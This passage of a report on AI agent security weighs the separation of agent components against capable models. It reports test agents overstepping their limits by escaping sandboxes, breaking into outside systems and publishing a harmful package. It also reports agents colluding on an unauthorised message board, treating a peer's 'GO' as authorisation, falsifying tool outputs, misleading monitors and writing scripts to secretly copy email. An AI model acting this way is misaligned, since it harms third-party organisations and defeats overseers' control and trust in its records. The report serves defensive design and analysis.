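Automatic alerts can draw attention to a problem sooner. IMDA suggests alerts for repeated failed calls and attempts at unauthorised access. *Zero-Trust for Agents* (Bouzoukas, 2025), an untested proposal, gives the example of an agent that usually makes five calls an hour and suddenly makes 500. Such alerts work better for a component with a narrow job. A second email from the Sender in one month is suspicious, whereas a general assistant may send dozens of emails on an ordinary day.

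Once someone finds a problem, the operator can revoke the Sender's credential and leave the Finder and the Reader running. But revocation may not affect everything a component has started. *Authorization Architectures* lists sub-agents, stored data and calls still waiting to run as unsolved cases, and says revocation doesn't spread automatically to agents in other organisations.

The operator then tries to undo the effects. Like Fokou, Bouzoukas recommends saving a snapshot before critical actions, although he acknowledges that some effects cannot be cleanly reversed. A snapshot can restore a deleted file, but restoring a whole database may also erase legitimate changes made since. The agent must not be able to delete the snapshots, since the agent at PocketOS deleted the backups. Nobody can unsend the invoice email, so Ana has to warn accounting and, if the payment has gone out, contact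 the bank.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

European Union law will require some organisations to keep such records. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime so that people can trace what happened. Providers must retain the logs and make them available to the authorities. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system, intervene in its operation and interrupt it.

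These duties do not apply yet. A law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to systems used in listed fields such as employment and education, and the later one to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

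The invoice assistant would probably not count as high-risk. An agent that ranks job applicants might, but *Authorization Architectures* notes that a system isn't high-risk just because it works in a listed field. The Act exempts some systems that perform narrow procedural or preparatory tasks without materially influencing a decision, but it never exempts systems that profile people. It also specifies what the records must make possible but not how to build the system, so it doesn't require hash chains or separate components.

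## How well separation holds against capable agents

Most of the tests described so far measured defences against attacks people had written in advance. A capable agent can also look for weaknesses that nobody thought to test. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models they were testing had broken into other organisations' systems. These incidents are relevant to five objections to relying on separation.

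### More capable agents find more flaws

A boundary consists of software, software has flaws, and a more capable agent can find more of them.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. The agents ran in sandboxes that, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), were supposed to keep most of them off the internet and apart from each other. The agents found previously unknown flaws, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. They also gained administrator rights over one of OpenAI's research clusters. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them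 joined the attack. OpenAI has since added network controls and begun moving risky work into stricter sandboxes. It also requires monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever it trains or tests them with tools.

On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had accessed real systems at three organisations during similar tests. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the partner that provided the test environments, knew about the error. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged that Anthropic had largely relied on a single layer of defence. Anthropic now blocks attempts to probe or leave a test environment before they run, and asks its partners to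 verify the isolation before every evaluation.

Only the OpenAI incident directly supports the objection, because its agents got past a working boundary. In early July, OpenAI's security team closed a route it knew about and rebuilt the affected service, but by 8 July agents had reached the internet again and set up a new message board. Anthropic's models had no boundary to get past, so its incidents show the danger of assuming that one exists. US Rep. Casar's office complained in a letter that the earliest of these three incidents went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic didn't identify a fourth incident, from January, until August.

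Whether separation holds depends on the number of agents as well as their skill. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its tests. If each of 20,000 agents has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is about 86% (1 − 0.9999^20,000).

Adding a second, equally strong layer helps much less if the agents can communicate. If they can't, a single agent has to get past both layers, and the chance that any of the 20,000 does so is about 0.02%. But if one agent gets past the first layer and tells the others how, all 20,000 can work on the second. The chance that at least one gets past both is then about 75% (0.865^2).

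The best reply to the objection is therefore to combine layers with a way to stop the agents when a layer fails. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring of this kind of behaviour using what it learned from the investigation.

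More capable models can also help defenders, and both companies now use models to look for flaws in their own sandboxes. Anthropic's automated review of its recent internal evaluations found no case of a model breaking out of the company's own sandbox to reach outside resources. Models did use several configuration errors, but without compromising anything outside the sandbox.

Designers can also give agents less reason to look for a way out. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks in the test had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm that every task has a solution.

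Instructions also help, although they don't enforce anything. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's scaffold and standing instructions could reduce its model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during these tests more than 100-fold. In the example above, a 100-fold reduction would cut the chance of an escape through one layer from 86% to about 2%. These results support the view, reported in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

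### Trusted software can act on an agent's output

A sandbox limits only the programs that run inside it, so a program outside it can still read the agent's output and act on it with broader permissions. For example, a coding assistant may be able to write files in only one folder, while the programmer's other tools open those files with all of her permissions.

Ziv Karliner, head of the security company Pillar Security, wrote in SC Media that his researchers had presented seven sandbox escapes involving popular coding tools. In each case, the boundary failed because of how the restricted agent interacted with trusted software outside its sandbox. Karliner was describing his own company's research, and seven selected cases aren't enough to tell how common the problem is.

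One of Anthropic's incidents shows that the trusted software can even belong to an unrelated organization. A Claude model published a harmful software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran the package, including a security company's scanner that installs new packages to check them for malware. The model hadn't targeted the company, but it obtained credentials from the scanner and used them to access more of the company's systems.

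The scanner was a confused deputy, like the Tymshare compiler. It also processed untrusted input, had access to credentials and could communicate externally, which are the three properties in Meta's Rule of Two. A designer who applied the rule only to AI agents would have missed the scanner.

The natural response is to extend the boundary to every program that handles the agent's output. OpenAI is doing some of this by isolating software that an attack could compromise while it processes a model's output. The invoice assistant's designer could list in the Sender's contract every program that opens the email and what each may do. The list might include accounting's mail filter, a tool that extracts amounts from PDFs and an accountant's AI assistant. The extraction tool could run in a sandbox without credentials and return only a number.

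This works when the output goes to known recipients. Nobody can list everyone who might run a package from a public registry, so an agent that doesn't need to publish anything shouldn't be able to. If an agent does need to publish, someone should check each publication first.

### Permitted actions can add up to harm

Suppose a customer-service agent can refund up to $50 without approval. A gate that checks only the size of each refund will allow 3,000 refunds of $50, totaling $150,000, because each one is within the limit.

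*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, which draws on 89 sources, proposes seven requirements for authorising agents' actions. According to the paper, existing mechanisms most clearly fail to meet the one it calls "aggregation bounds", a limit on the total effect of many actions.

Limits on totals are hard to enforce partly because authorisation systems usually decide on one call at a time. *Authorization Architectures* also takes the single tool call as its basic unit of analysis. To limit a total, a system has to track earlier calls from every agent, session and credential that could contribute to it. It also has to handle calls that arrive together. If a shop allows $1,000 of refunds a day and agents have already made $950, two agents can each check the total, find $50 left and pay it out. The system can prevent this by reserving the money before either payment goes out.

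Disclosed information is harder to add up than money. Suppose an agent can't reveal anyone's salary but can say whether it is above a given figure. Each answer can halve the remaining range, so 17 answers are enough to find a whole-dollar salary below $131,072 (2^17). A limit of ten questions a day wouldn't prevent this, because someone could continue the next day. It would also block a manager with a legitimate question about each of 17 employees. The system would have to track which questions concern the same person and calculate what the answers reveal together.

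Every agent in a chain can have valid permissions while together they gather more information than anyone meant to release. *Authorization Architectures* therefore places aggregation in the graph that tracks information, separate from the graph that tracks authority. If the agents send that information to services at several companies, there may be no single company that can see all of it.

Agents can also combine their work. In the OpenAI incident, agents pooled their discoveries, and Wijk and colleagues found that they reached milestones none could have reached alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to produce information for the group. A limit on each agent's activity would not have accounted for what the group could do.

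The best available defense is a hard limit enforced at the resource itself, wherever the effect has a clear unit such as dollars, emails or deleted files. If the payment service refuses to refund more than $1,000 a day across all agents, an error that goes unnoticed for a week costs at most $7,000. Elastic least privilege applies a similar limit to permissions, although its budget limits exposure rather than harm. For information, keeping the data away from the agent is usually more reliable than counting what the agent reveals.

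### Components that run the same model can share its errors

Having one component propose actions and another approve them works best if the two make different mistakes. Suppose a planner proposes a harmful action in 5% of cases and a reviewer misses 10% of harmful actions. If their errors are independent, a harmful action goes through in 0.5% of cases. But if both components run the same model, the reviewer may be especially likely to miss the planner's mistakes. If it misses 60% of the planner's harmful actions, the rate rises to 3%.

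Agents may also accept each other's approval when neither has the authority to give it. In the OpenAI incident, one agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's system because its task didn't authorise this. Another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorisation. Influence can become concentrated without anyone planning it. Wijk and colleagues examined a random sample of 30 agents' work and found that nine had received assignments originating with a single coordinating agent.

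A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can adopt the agent's errors. Claude Mythos 5, which published the harmful package, repeatedly reasoned that its environment was a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't. When Anthropic later tested new monitors on the record of this incident, the reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated and that no real harm was occurring. The monitors did catch the company's other incidents.

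Agents that share a model can still disagree. Some of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack after reading the same message board, and others objected to particular tactics. Anthropic also showed separate instances of the same model the tool results from the Mythos 5 incident, one at a time and without the earlier context. These instances were much more likely to recognise a real system. This suggests that what a reviewer sees can matter as much as which model it runs.

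A designer can therefore give the reviewer the proposed action and the relevant facts, but not the planner's explanation, as Anthropic does with the classifier in Claude Code. That classifier would have blocked two of the three incidents Anthropic first disclosed. Anthropic's new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but they were developed after the incidents, so new kinds of failure would be a harder test.

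Using a different model for review may also help, although models trained on similar data can share weaknesses. Whichever models a designer uses, a message from one agent shouldn't authorise another to act. If the executor accepts approvals only from the policy gate or an authorised person, a "GO" message between agents has no effect on what runs.

### Usefulness favours general agents

A general agent with broad permissions can handle requests that its designer didn't foresee, so users and developers may prefer it even if a divided system is safer. This objection to separation is part of an older debate about whether advanced AI would consist of specialised services or unified agents.

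Eric Drexler, then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the case for services in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). His argument has roughly six steps:

1. AI systems are products that people develop to perform tasks. A system can become very good at a task without having aims of its own about the wider world.
2. AI research also consists of tasks, so developers can automate it gradually. AI can then speed up its own development through many separate systems, without a single agent that rewrites itself.
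3. If the available services include one that develops new services, the whole collection can eventually cover almost any task. General ability can belong to the collection instead of one agent.
4. Each service can have a bounded task, with limits on its time, resources and effects. Optimising strongly for such a task doesn't require open-ended goals.
5. People can use some services to check others. Collusion is avoidable if these services differ in their knowledge, abilities and roles.
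6. A unified general agent would therefore offer little that the services couldn't provide, so people could have the benefits without depending on one.

Drexler regarded agents as one kind of service, to be used where an agent is the right product for the job.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, replied in *Comments on CAIS* (2019), whose title abbreviates Drexler's term "comprehensive AI services". He found it plausible that services would replace people in many jobs before anyone built a single system with superhuman general ability. But he argued that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while less powerful ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He added that many complex tasks don't divide neatly, because each part depends on an understanding of the whole, and that interfaces designed for people to understand may perform worse than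 ones a system learns for itself.

The writer Gwern Branwen had already argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems limited to giving information would lose to agents for two reasons. An agent can act without waiting for a person, which makes it more commercially useful. It can also become better at thinking, because it can choose what to read, which experiments to run and when to use other software.

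The economist Robin Hanson was more sympathetic to Drexler. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), he compared AI services to an economy in which many firms supply one another. Whether one system could dominate would depend on how "lumpy" progress is, or how much of it comes from a few large advances instead of many small ones. He saw little reason to expect AI to be much lumpier than other technologies.

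The agents in use in 2026 partly support each of these views. Developers have built many services, as Drexler expected. A study cited in *Authorization Architectures* counted 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public MCP repositories, and a growing share of them could take actions. But in products such as OpenClaw and Claude Code, a general model chooses among the tools and acts on the results, as Gwern predicted. This evidence doesn't settle whether agents outcompete simpler systems everywhere, since a fixed workflow can still do a routine job such as sending invoices.

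The tests of CaMeL support the second half of Ngo's dilemma. Its fixed plans reduced task completion, although the loss was smaller for the strongest models and may shrink further. The first half also looks serious, because Anthropic's testing before release didn't reveal how far Mythos 5 would go to finish a task.

Hanson's view is harder to judge. Many developers supply tools and several companies sell capable models, which fits his picture of an economy. But a single general model can fill nearly every role in an agent system, from planner to reviewer, so ability has become less divided than it might appear from the number of tools.

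The 2026 incidents raise the most doubt about the step in Drexler's argument that relies on bounded tasks. OpenAI's agents each had a specific task, yet some began to collect access and credentials for the group. Anthropic found no sign that its models pursued goals beyond their assigned exercises, but they still attacked real systems. Bounding an agent's goal isn't enough if it can use unlimited means. Drexler's proposal also included limits on resources and effects, and these failed or were missing. His argument about collusion relied on differences between systems, so the incidents don't refute it, because one internal model accounted for most of the activity in OpenAI's case.

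The best reply to the fifth objection is to separate a model's generality from its authority. A general model can read invoices as the Reader without having permission to send them. Karliner suggests letting an agent examine financial records and propose corrections, but requiring separate authorisation to change a supplier's bank details or issue a payment. This keeps much of the benefit of a general model, though the agent will sometimes have to wait for permission. Drexler's argument is then useful as advice about permissions, even if he was wrong about how developers would divide abilities.

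### How strong the evidence is

Separation can reduce damage from mistakes and from outside manipulation, and it can contain a capable model that works against its limits. The evidence for these three claims differs greatly.

The claim about mistakes has strong support when the mistaken action falls outside the component's permissions. Testers can check directly that the system blocks such actions, and Jing's paired runs provide some measured support for sandboxes. But field evidence is limited, and none of the studies described here compares how often divided and general agents cause accidents in ordinary work. Separation also does little about mistakes that the permissions allow, such as sending the wrong invoice to accounting.

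The evidence for the claim about manipulation is strong for some designs and moderate overall. Multi-CaMeL stopped every attack in its benchmark, and Dongol's proof explains why removing tools before an agent reads hostile text can work. These results mainly concern whether an attacker can choose the agent's actions. They offer less assurance about what a permitted message contains, about attackers who adapt to the defence, and about systems whose users have added tools or changed the defaults.

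There is only weak evidence that separation can contain a capable model that works against its limits. OpenAI's incident shows that a sandbox alone isn't reliable enough. It doesn't show that a fully divided agent would fail, because OpenAI ran the tests without the monitors and other safeguards it uses elsewhere. The outside investigation doesn't settle this either. Greenblatt (2026) notes in his own summary of it that the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was out of scope. The investigators also had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

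A model that works against its limits may also interfere with the evidence of what it did. Wijk and colleagues found that agents falsified some tool outputs in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Every example they saw was small, but this is a reason to keep records outside the agent's environment.

Training can make such behaviour less common but hasn't eliminated it. In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer Claude models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic cautions that this result may not predict what the newer models would do on real systems, because they acted only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

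In a later case with no known attacker, an agent whose context had been reset wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reported that OpenAI disclosed the case on 18 November 2026. OpenAI thought that training models to resist prompt injection might have contributed, but wasn't sure. If the agent had run the scripts, a mail credential that worked only for approved recipients would have blocked the copying, unless the agent could obtain another credential.

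That condition is the hardest to guarantee against a capable model. A convincing test would give such a model many attempts to defeat a complete system that has separate credentials, a policy gate, isolated sandboxes and independent monitoring. Outside testers would need access to every result, including cases where the system blocked legitimate work.
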